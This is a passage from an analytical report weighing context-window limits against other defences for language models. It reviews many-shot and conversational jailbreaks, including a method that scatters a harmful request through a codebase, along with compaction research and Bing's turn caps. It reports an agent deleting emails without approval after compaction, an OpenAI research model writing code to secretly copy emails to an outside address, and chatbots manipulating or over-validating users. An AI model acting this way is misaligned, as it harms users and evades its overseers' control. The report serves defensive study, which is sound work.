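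Chen used short summaries, so the 30% figure is probably too high for products that allow more space. The rule survived in 23% of summaries with a 15-word budget and 88% of those with a 300-word budget. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for rules that an organisation had made for itself, such as a spending limit, but by 6 points for things that models already tend to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number. A context limit can remove rules that exist only in the text, but not safety training, which is in the model's weights.

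### Lower limits mean more summaries

A smaller context window fills up sooner, so an agent has to summarise its context, or compact it, more often during the same job. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied the token count that triggered compaction in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. At 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, those two models and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.7 to 2 times. A security limit of 32,000 tokens would presumably require many more summaries.

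In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no wrapping it in new code, and no internet access. The first message stated the rules once. The table shows the average number of rules missing from the agents' summaries.

| Summary | Rules missing, out of three |
|---|---|
| First | 0.92 |
| Tenth | 1.93 |
| Fifteenth | 2.41 |
| Thirtieth | 2.65 |

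The losses built up from one summary to the next, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. They varied widely by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries missing 2.73 of the rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's missing 0.51. The agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so a lost rule can't have caused them to start.

An operator might not notice that compaction has removed an instruction. Changing the compaction threshold hardly affected the task scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, because an agent can reread its files to see what it was building, but the files usually don't show what it was told not to do. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6% of users' requests for features, but 37% of their instructions to leave something alone.

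There is one argument on the other side, which is that a summary of a short text keeps more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, placed users' instructions in the records of agents at work, then had several models summarise the records. With 10,000 tokens to summarise, the summaries kept up to about 90% of the instructions. With 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two standard prompts. But it takes ten summaries of 10,000 tokens to cover the same ground as one of 100,000. If each keeps a given rule 90% of the time, the rule survives all ten 35% of the time:

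0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

On these figures, a lower limit neither helps nor harms. The estimate assumes that summarising an earlier summary is as likely to lose a rule as summarising the original conversation, which nobody seems to have tested.

### Two incidents

The best-known case of a lost instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to an email inbox and told it to suggest deletions but not act without approval. It began deleting emails anyway. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue explained that the inbox's size had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

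*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By Yue's account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, so the earlier trial probably never tested compaction. Any operator who sets a limit should test the product with enough text to exceed it.

This explanation comes from Yue, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), and no independent investigation appears to have confirmed it. Forgetting also can't explain everything, because Yue's screenshots show that the agent kept deleting emails despite several orders to stop.

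Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 of them afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the user's instruction.

Compaction can also go wrong when the summary is accurate. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI reported in November 2026. During a training run, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness. After a compaction whose summary correctly described that document, the model began looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned, then wrote code to send secret copies of outgoing emails to an outside address. OpenAI's automatic monitoring found the code, which never ran. Compaction appears to have triggered the change,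 but the cause was not a lost rule.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to store the rules separately and restore them word for word after every compaction. When Chen did this, violations fell from 30% to zero. The rules took up about 47 tokens, which would fit under a very tight cap. In a separate test, the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so restoring the rules didn't make them refuse too much.

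Restoring a rule doesn't always work so well. In the inbox experiment, repeating the user's instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them. An agent whose task has changed may not follow the earlier rule.

Someone also has to identify the rules. Operators can mark their own in the system prompt, but users add rules in the middle of a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list kept more than 90% of instructions, while ordinary summaries kept 17% on average. A model choosing between two answers picked the one that respected the instruction 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% without it, which is barely better than chance. The small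 model might still miss a rule that the user only implies.

### Intent spread over several messages

Earlier messages can matter even if they contain no instructions. Suppose a user mentions that a former partner has moved away to avoid them, and forty messages later asks how to find an address from a name. The question is ordinary on its own, and a model that no longer has the earlier message in its context will probably answer it.

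A rough calculation shows how much a model can lose this way. Suppose one user in 1,000 has a harmful purpose, and a conversation contains three messages that are each ten times as likely to come from such a user as from anyone else. If the three clues are independent:

odds of a harmful purpose = (1/999) × 10 × 10 × 10 ≈ 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%, which is enough reason for caution. For a model that has only the last message, the odds are 10/999, or a probability of about 1%, so it has no good reason to refuse, however well its developers trained it.

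OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives some evidence that earlier context helps in practice. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it answers a later request. In tests with long conversations, safe responses rose by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests compared ChatGPT before and after the update, so they don't measure the effect of removing earlier messages. Still, the improvement depends on the model having those messages, which truncation would remove.

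Clearing a model's conversation history can occasionally make it safer. In Salmani and Lewis's simulated conversations, the assistant's replies became much less safe over time, so clearing the history might have made them as safe as they were at the start. But it would also have removed the evidence that the user kept returning to the same harmful goal.

Short notes may preserve the evidence without the whole history. OpenAI has a separate model write "safety summaries", which are brief factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations, so they also help when a user starts a new session, which turn caps and input caps encourage. On GPT-5.5 Instant, the ability to use context from other conversations raised safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

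The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy over more than 4,000 evaluations, and a mistaken note could make the model wary of someone who has done nothing wrong. OpenAI found that the notes made no meaningful difference to which responses users preferred in everyday chats. It keeps the notes for a limited time. At launch they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would not have helped catch a user who split a request for help with a cyberattack over several sessions.

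## Defences that leave the window long

The last premise in the case for a limit is that no other defence works as well with less loss of capability. But a limit is not very effective against many-shot jailbreaking, since Claude 2.0 would still have answered many harmful requests under a cap of 32,000 tokens. Another defence only has to stop more of these attacks than the cap would, without reducing capability more.

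A defence can make the attack weaker at the start, which raises C in the power law, or slow its growth with each extra example, which lowers α. Most studies report success rates instead of curves, so it isn't always clear which one a defence has changed.

### Training on the attack

In Anthropic's 2024 experiments, ordinary safety training raised C but did not change α. The researchers then tried two kinds of training aimed at the attack itself. In one, the model learned from attacks containing up to ten examples, with a harmless answer after each attack. In the other, a smaller Claude 2.0 model wrote its own answers to such attacks, and a scoring model penalised the harmful ones. Both raised C again, but neither slowed the rate at which the attack became more effective as examples were added.

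After the supervised version of this training, examples of harmless answers in the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, because the model had already learned to give one. Examples of harmful answers had as strong an effect as before. The training had evidently taught the model to give harmless answers without teaching it to disregard harmful examples in the prompt.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later got better results in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were attacks of 8 to 65 examples that ended with a refusal or a polite reply. The rest were ordinary chats and number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from the examples in the prompt. In half of the attacks, invented labels replaced the special markers that identify the speaker.

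The table shows the share of inappropriate answers under the longest attacks tested, which had 48 examples (28 for the third set of requests). Each figure is the average of two AI judges' results. "Markers removed" means the attacker had to use invented labels.

| Questions | Original model | Markers removed | After training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set used in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
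| Harmful requests, second set | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Training also reduced the effect of adding examples. On three of the four sets, extra examples no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the fourth, which was used in training, the likelihood still rose with more examples, but slowly.

The model kept most of its ordinary abilities. It learned from harmless examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. Its score on a general conversation test went from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10, which is within the margin of error. It did clearly worse only in long, harmless chats, where the judges preferred the original model's replies about 53% of the time and the trained model's about 20%. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied ordinary conversations in the training data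 would fix this.

### Why the two training results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery credit the invented labels, without which, they write, the trained model didn't generalise beyond its training data. The length of the training attacks looks at least as important. Anthropic trained on attacks of up to 10 examples and tested the supervised version on attacks of up to 30, so the test included longer attacks than the training did. The Llama model was trained on attacks of up to 65 examples and tested on attacks of at most 48, so its flat curves don't show what would happen with longer attacks than those in its training.

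The paper also wrongly gives Llama 3.1's context window as 8,192 tokens, which was the size for the older Llama 3. The correct figure is 128,000 tokens, and Kim and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter model at that length.

The mistake matters because Ackerman and Panickssery estimate where their defence would fail. They extended the one curve that still fell, and expect harmful answers to return at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's window, but it is a quarter of it. The full window holds around 1,000 such examples, so the tests covered only the first sixteenth of it. They suggest that training on longer attacks might extend the protection, but nobody seems to have tried it on this model.

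So training can slow the attack's growth rather than only delay the attack, at least in one small model and over short distances. That result is too limited to rely on in a window of a million tokens.

### Warnings, refusals and speaker labels

A provider can also add text to the prompt before the model reads it. In tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic added a paragraph before the user's text warning that the question might be a trick, and a one-line reminder after the text. This cut the attack's success from 61% to 2%, and success stayed low at every length tested, from 8 examples to 205. Placing 20 refused questions before the attack instead lowered success only to 54%.

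According to the paper's main text, this test used only requests about deception, but the appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm. The appendix is probably right. With 205 examples and no defence, Claude 2.0 answered 73% of the deception requests and an average of 59% across the four categories, which is much closer to the 61% in this test.

The team didn't measure how the warning affected harmless requests. It might make a model refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses. They also didn't test the warning against an attacker who knew about it and wrote the prompt to get round it. The result is strong enough to justify running both tests on current models, since a warning uses perhaps a hundred tokens and leaves the rest of the window free.

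Removing speaker markers from the user's text is even easier. On Llama 3.1 8B it nearly eliminated harmful answers on three of the four sets, although insults remained common. But on Claude 2.0, changing the labels had seemed to make the attack stronger, and α stayed about the same. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't follow the unfamiliar labels. If so, the defence will work less well on more capable models, which can follow them. Providers should probably remove the markers anyway, because few honest users need them, but they shouldn't rely on this defence alone.

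### One refusal at the end

The position of added text seems to matter more than its quantity. Chen and colleagues added a single refusal to many-shot prompts, and it worked far better at the end, after the user's request, than at the start. In the middle, it reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only to 42.5%.

SafeEnd is the version with the refusal at the end. The example is always the same question about bypassing security checks, followed by a short refusal. The table shows attack success on HarmBench before and after adding the example, including for the two attacks that work through conversation.

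| Model | Many-shot | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% → 4.2% | 77.0% → 0% | 60.0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% → 3.5% | 48.8% → 0% | 42.0% → 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 46.0% → 0% | 89.3% → 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 57.0% → 0% | 36.4% → 0% |

Results on a second set of harmful requests were similar. Between 32 and 256 examples, the many-shot attack never succeeded more than 4.2% of the time on any of the four models in that test. This suggests that SafeEnd stops the attack's success rate from rising with more examples over that range, though Chen and colleagues don't report the curves that would confirm it.

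The measured side effects are small. On two tests of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama's rate of wrongful refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Qwen's rose from 19.3% to 19.7% and from 1.6% to 3.2%. MUSE, a method that trains the model to resist harmful conversations, raised Llama's rate on the first test to 28%. Scores on two long-document benchmarks, Loong and LongBench v2, fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points across the four models in the table. The extra text delayed Llama's answer by about a twentieth of a second.

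If these figures hold up, SafeEnd is better than any cap. It protects against attacks in short conversations, which a cap mostly misses, and it leaves long documents almost untouched. But there are reasons to wait for a replication. All sixteen conversation tests, across four models and two sets of requests, ended at exactly zero, which is unusually clean. The prompts listed in the paper's appendix average only about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, so they are weak evidence about an attack that fills a long window. An automated judge scored the answers. The example is fixed and public, so an attacker can prepare for it, and Chen and colleagues leave tests against such attackers to future work.

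### Defences inside the model

A provider that runs its own model can also change the model's computation as it runs, for example by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's activations. Ackerman and Panickssery tried many versions of steering, hoping to help Llama distinguish its own words from a user's imitation of them. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also damaged ordinary learning from examples. This result gives some support to Anthropic's worry that harmful and harmless in-context learning share a mechanism.

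Lowet and Kurzeja had more success with a broader approach in *Constitutional Adapters* (2026). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a provider can attach to a finished model. To train one, they had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and conversations in which characters follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of the values it wants the model to have. They trained another adapter on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content. Neither set of documents contained jailbreaks. They then subtracted the handbook adapter from the constitution adapter, which removed what the two had in common, such as writing style.

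To test the effect of length, Lowet and Kurzeja inserted up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between the system prompt and a jailbreak. The target was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. With no defence, it resisted 45% of the attacks when there was no padding, 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536. A system prompt about safety helped when it was close to the attack, but its benefit shrank as the padding grew, and eventually the model did worse with it than without it. The adapters kept working at every length.

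Their explanation is that a model pays less attention to a distant instruction, while an adapter acts on every token. A product that relies on its system prompt could therefore benefit somewhat from a shorter window. It might get the same benefit by repeating the prompt after the user's text, which would fit the results for warnings and SafeEnd.

The padding was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show how adapters affect the growth of a many-shot attack. Adapters helped in long conversations but were far from a complete defence. Crescendo's success rate was 99% against the undefended model and 65% to 83% against the adapter, depending on the training run.

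Lowet and Kurzeja call the cost in wrongful refusals, coding and tool use moderate, but their tables show a large one:

| Measure | No defence | With the adapter, over three training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 5% | 12% to 40% |
| Coding tasks passed | 46% | 24% to 27% |
| Tool calls correct | 78% | 61% to 71% |

A version that acts on activations instead of weights did less damage to coding, and the model passed 35% to 40% of tasks. Both versions weaken the model for everyone, including someone who wants ten lines of code and would never be affected by a cap of 32,000 tokens. The adapter's main advantage is that a provider can adjust its strength, and could use it only in sessions that another system has flagged. For general use on a coding product, even a tight cap might do less harm than the adapter.

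### Classifiers that read the answer

A classifier can block a harmful answer regardless of how the attacker elicited it. The model may still write the answer, so C and α don't change, but the user never receives it in full.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate model based on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

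Judging the question and answer together helps against an attack that suits long windows. The attacker scatters the parts of a harmful request through a large body of harmless text, such as a program, and has the model reassemble them. Anthropic's previous classifiers judged inputs and outputs separately and could miss this attack. Safety training has a similar gap. Fu and colleagues found that models refuse implied requests much less reliably than stated ones. These tricks also make the model's answers less useful. In a test on Claude Opus 4, two of them lowered its score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

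People hired to break the new system made roughly 198,000 attempts over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. The previous system had 13 in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate, although a rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain. No method got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

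The system has little effect on honest users. During a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests. The first published version of these classifiers refused 0.38% and increased the computing needed by 23%. The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the classifiers it replaces, so if those also added about 23%, it adds less than 1%.

These results cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Long inputs were also largely untested, because Cunningham and colleagues cut the texts to 20,000 tokens when comparing probes and didn't break down the attackers' attempts by length.

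### Detection at almost a million tokens

Google DeepMind has tested much longer inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They hid harmful requests in whole codebases and made similar harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise short harmful requests as stories.

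| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmful long prompts missed | Disguised short prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring stretch | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% |

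Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt fails because a harmful request of 200 tokens is only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt and barely changes the average. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests scores every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score, which harmless code elsewhere can't lower. However, a longer prompt has more stretches that could cause a false alarm, and one design of this general kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

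Checking a prompt with a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model judge it. The best arrangement used the probe for most prompts and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since put probes like these into Gemini.

This greatly weakens the argument for limiting prompts to the length a guard can check, which looked strong for most of the guards in *LongGuard*. A guard that misses 3% of harmful requests at nearly a million tokens would allow a window that long. It would wrongly flag about one in 80 harmless long prompts, but a cap would reject all of them.

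The chosen probe had more trouble with disguised requests than with long prompts. It missed 42.5% of the disguised short requests, all of which would fit within an ordinary context cap. The experiment doesn't test many-shot jailbreaking directly, because its long prompts did not contain hundreds of harmful examples. A many-shot prompt should be easier to detect, since it has harmful text throughout.

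### Training together with a cap

The best case for a cap is in combination with training. Training raises C, so an attacker needs a longer prompt, and the cap only has to be shorter than that prompt. Anthropic's researchers doubted that this would last, because combined attacks lower C again. The table shows how much difference that could make to the prompt length needed for a 50% chance of a harmful answer. It uses the same illustrative values as before: C = 2, α = 0.3, K = 0 and 270 tokens per example.

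| Defence | Plain attack | Combined attack that lowers C by 20% | Combined attack that lowers C by 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 tokens | 4,600 | 1,900 |
| Training that doubles C | 93,000 | 44,000 | 17,000 |
| Training that cuts α to 0.1 | 10.8 million | 1.2 million | 65,000 |

Suppose a provider doubles C through training and caps the window at 64,000 tokens. The plain attack no longer fits in the window. A combined attack that lowers C by 20% still fits, but lowering the cap to 32,000 would stop it. If the attack lowered C by 40%, the cap would have to be below 17,000, which is too small for most coding agents. The provider would have to keep shrinking the window as attackers improved, or keep training the model.

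Slowing the growth works better at first, because the plain attack then needs more text than any leading model accepts. But this defence is more fragile than it looks, because small improvements to an attack shorten the required prompt more when the curve is shallow. The 40% reduction shortens it from 10.8 million tokens to 65,000. Training that both raises C and lowers α would leave much more margin. The size of the reductions in practice is uncertain, because the published curves don't give a reliable value for K.

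Combining training with a cap makes sense for a product that needs little context. If Ackerman and Panickssery's estimate is right, their trained Llama model would be safe from the plain attack with a cap of 16,000 tokens, half the length at which they expect it to fail. The bookshop's assistant could accept that cap without losing anything. For a downloadable model, training has to work without a cap, and anyone with the weights can undo the training.

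### How the alternatives compare with a cap

For a product that needs long inputs, some other defence probably works as well as a cap on the context window, with smaller drawbacks. Classifiers have the strongest support, because companies have tested them on leading models and real traffic. They also catch attacks short enough to fit under a cap. Warnings and SafeEnd seem to have even smaller drawbacks, but they need independent tests against attackers who know about them. In the table, "growth" means how much more effective the attack becomes as the prompt gets longer.

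| Defence | Main result | Starting strength or growth? | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks of up to 10 examples | Attack needs more examples | Lowers starting strength only | Not reported |
| Training on attacks of up to 65 examples | 21.5–96.5% success falls to 1–4% | Slows growth up to 48 examples | Slightly worse long chats |
| Removing speaker markers | Strong on a small model, except for insults | Slows growth on some tests with Llama, not with Claude 2.0 | Probably very small |
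| Warnings before and after the input | 61% falls to 2% | Success stays low up to 205 examples | Not measured |
| Refusals before the input | 61% falls to 54% | Little effect on either | Not measured |
| One refusal after the request | 10–64% falls to about 4% | Success stays low up to 256 examples | Under 1 point on long documents |
| Constitutional adapters | Hold up through 65,000 tokens of padding | Not tested with many examples | Coding success falls by almost half |
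| Classifiers on questions and answers | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | Neither; they block the answer | One request in 2,000 flagged |
| Probes on long inputs | 3% of harmful requests missed near a million tokens | Neither; they flag the prompt | 1.2% of harmless long prompts flagged |
| Input cap of 32,000 tokens | Claude 2.0 still answers roughly 29–64% | Neither; it cuts the attack short | Every longer input refused or cut |

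## Where limits have been used and where they fit

The best-known context limit outside a laboratory is the turn cap that Microsoft put on its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Microsoft's main aim was to stop strange behaviour in long conversations, although some users were provoking that behaviour on purpose.

### Bing's turn cap

Microsoft opened the chatbot to a wide audience on 7 February 2023 with no limit on conversation length. Users soon published alarming transcripts. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* describes the most famous one, in which the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack computers and spread misinformation. It then declared its love for him and argued that his marriage was unhappy. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot could turn testy "if you talk to it long enough".

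A week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that the trouble appeared in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages.

On 17 February Microsoft capped Bing conversations at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* gave confusion in long sessions as the reason. After the fifth exchange, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, which cleared the context. According to Microsoft, the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 exchanges, and about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

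The cap probably interrupted more people than those figures suggest. Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% had at least 15, which is more than the cap of 5 exchanges even if Microsoft counted the chatbot's replies as messages, so the cap would have cut short at least one session in ten. Early testers may have held unusually long conversations, though, so the share among ordinary users could have been lower.

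Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Four days after introducing the cap, Microsoft raised it to 6 exchanges per session and 60 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* said that many users wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively, and that internal testing wouldn't typically have produced such long sessions. But Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, pointed to a public support thread from November 2022 in which someone reported very similar behaviour during an earlier, quieter test.

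The limits continued to rise:

| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per session | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Most of these dates come from executives' posts quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023) and *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023). A Microsoft vice-president credited the rise on 8 March to "steady progress with quality of experience", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that Microsoft first tested the limit of 20 over a weekend. In June,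 users could also reopen and continue conversations that had reached the old limit, according to Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes*.

### What the Bing case can and can't show

Microsoft was also repairing the underlying fault. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, told Willison that the company had at first missed one kind of attack. If a user sent rude or strange messages for long enough, the model lost track of who had said what and predicted the user's next message instead of replying. In late February Microsoft introduced a tagging system that marked whether text came from the user, the model or a search result. gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023) reports that longer sessions depended on this change.

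The cap gave Microsoft time to make that repair. It also very likely prevented the worst conversations at first, because a session that ends after 5 questions can't reach the 15 at which the trouble had begun. But by June users could ask 30 questions, twice that number. If the chatbot was still behaving well at that length, the tagging system and other changes contributed more than the cap did.

Nobody can measure the effect of the cap alone, because Microsoft introduced other restrictions at the same time. Willison describes aggressive filters that ended conversations when users asked about the chatbot's opinions or feelings. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* found that the chatbot wouldn't answer "How are you?". Microsoft doesn't appear to have published counts of bad conversations before and after these changes, or to have kept a comparison group of users without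 the cap.

The case is also weak evidence about jailbreaks. Most published complaints were about hostile or bizarre answers, and few involved instructions for causing serious harm. In Salmani and Lewis's later tests, most of the decline in safety had happened by the sixth reply, which Bing's second cap would have allowed.

The cap's purpose changed over time. In September 2023 Parakhin wrote that hardly anyone reached 30 exchanges and called the limit "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start afresh, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). Microsoft later renamed the chatbot Copilot. It lifted the daily limit for free users in January 2024, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). In April it removed both limits for paying business customers, promising them "faster, more comprehensive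 responses". The change may have taken a while to reach everyone, because a business user was still complaining about the cap in May (Zhamatix, 2024, *Sorry, this conversation has reached its limit. Let's start a new chat*).

Copilot also limited the length of each message. Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* lists a maximum of 8,000 characters, or about 2,000 tokens, in two of the three modes for customers without a subscription. That leaves room for only seven examples of 270 tokens each, and that few examples rarely got Claude 2.0 to answer a harmful request. But the same customers could upload files of up to 1 megabyte, or around 250,000 tokens of plain text. The message limit would have offered little protection if the software passed a whole file to the model.

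### OpenAI's response to long conversations

OpenAI faced a more serious version of the problem in 2025, when people in acute mental distress were relying on ChatGPT. That August, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal thoughts, but after many more messages give an answer that broke its safety rules.

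OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards for long conversations, but it did not announce a cap. ChatGPT already suggested a break during very long sessions. OpenAI was also researching how to make the model respond safely when someone mentions suicidal thoughts in one chat and then opens another. A turn cap would make this situation more common because it forces people to open new chats. The safety summaries that OpenAI described in May 2026 are one way to address it.

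The statement includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how quickly the safeguards weakened or whether length was the cause. OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Such figures depend on how the company runs the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's API with its chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each and found large differences. Anyone choosing a turn cap should therefore test the finished product as well as the model.

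Some outsiders recommend shorter conversations. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the chats of Allan Brooks in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT had convinced Brooks, a Canadian business owner, that the fate of the world was in his hands. According to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler's suggestions include gently nudging users to end long sessions and start new ones. Unlike a turn cap, a nudge leaves the decision to the user.

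A plausible reason for this advice is that a new chat removes the earlier text that keeps the model on the same path. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that a chatbot deep in a long conversation can have difficulty recognising that the discussion has become absurd and correcting course, according to Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025). Gemini, which hadn't taken part in the original conversation, helped Brooks recover. But Gemini is also a different model, so his recovery doesn't show that a new ChatGPT session would have helped.

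A smaller context window probably wouldn't have protected Brooks. His exchanges with ChatGPT ran to more than a million words, or about 1.3 million tokens, which is more than the leading models of late 2026 can take in at once, so ChatGPT must already have been working from only part of the text. Adler found that OpenAI's classifiers could detect that ChatGPT was over-validating Brooks, but that nothing in the product acted on their warnings. Making the product respond to those warnings would have addressed the problem more directly than limiting the context window.

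### Input limits in security guidance

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security advice for software developers, recommends rejecting inputs above a "reasonable" size in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The entry warns that a very large input can slow down or crash a service, and that a flood of requests can leave the operator with an enormous bill. It also covers attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, but it doesn't give jailbreaks as a reason for limiting input size.

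A limit chosen to control costs can be far too high to stop a many-shot attack. At $8 per million tokens, an operator willing to spend 80 cents on a request could allow 100,000 tokens, which is enough for 370 examples.

OWASP's *Input threats* is more relevant to jailbreaks. It recommends limiting how often each user, account or session can call a model, partly to slow down people experimenting with attacks. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 attempts would take about a week at one attempt per minute. OWASP also warns that lower limits may make a product worse for its users.

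Limits of this kind slow the development of an attack but do little to stop one that already works. Attackers made roughly 198,000 attempts to find one serious weakness in Anthropic's newer classifiers. At one attempt per minute, a single account would need 137 days to make that many. A finished many-shot prompt needs only one request, and a ten-exchange conversation would take ten minutes.

In 2026, the size of a user's context window still depends largely on the product and the plan they pay for, as in the Gemini app. Anyone who pays can get a longer window, so these limits look more like commercial decisions than defences against attackers.

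### Three products

The case for a limit depends on five premises, whose strength varies by product. The table applies them to a form-filling assistant, a general-purpose API and a coding agent that reads files written by strangers.

| Premise | Form-filling assistant | General-purpose API | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer attacks are stronger | Sometimes | Sometimes | Not if the attack is one hidden sentence |
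| Short prompts are safe enough | Only with checks on the answers | No | No |
| Someone can enforce the limit | Yes, the operator | Yes, the provider | Yes, if the software tracks where text came from |
| The lost capability is tolerable | Yes | Not for many customers | Only if the limit covers strangers' text alone |
| No cheaper defence does as well | A cap costs almost nothing here | Classifiers probably do better | Restricting the agent's actions does better |

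Suppose a town council has an assistant that helps residents apply for parking permits. Reasonable limits would be 300 tokens per message and 4,000 for the whole request. If the council's instructions take up 1,500 tokens, 2,500 remain for the conversation. If a typical message is 40 tokens and a reply is 80, that is enough for about 20 exchanges.

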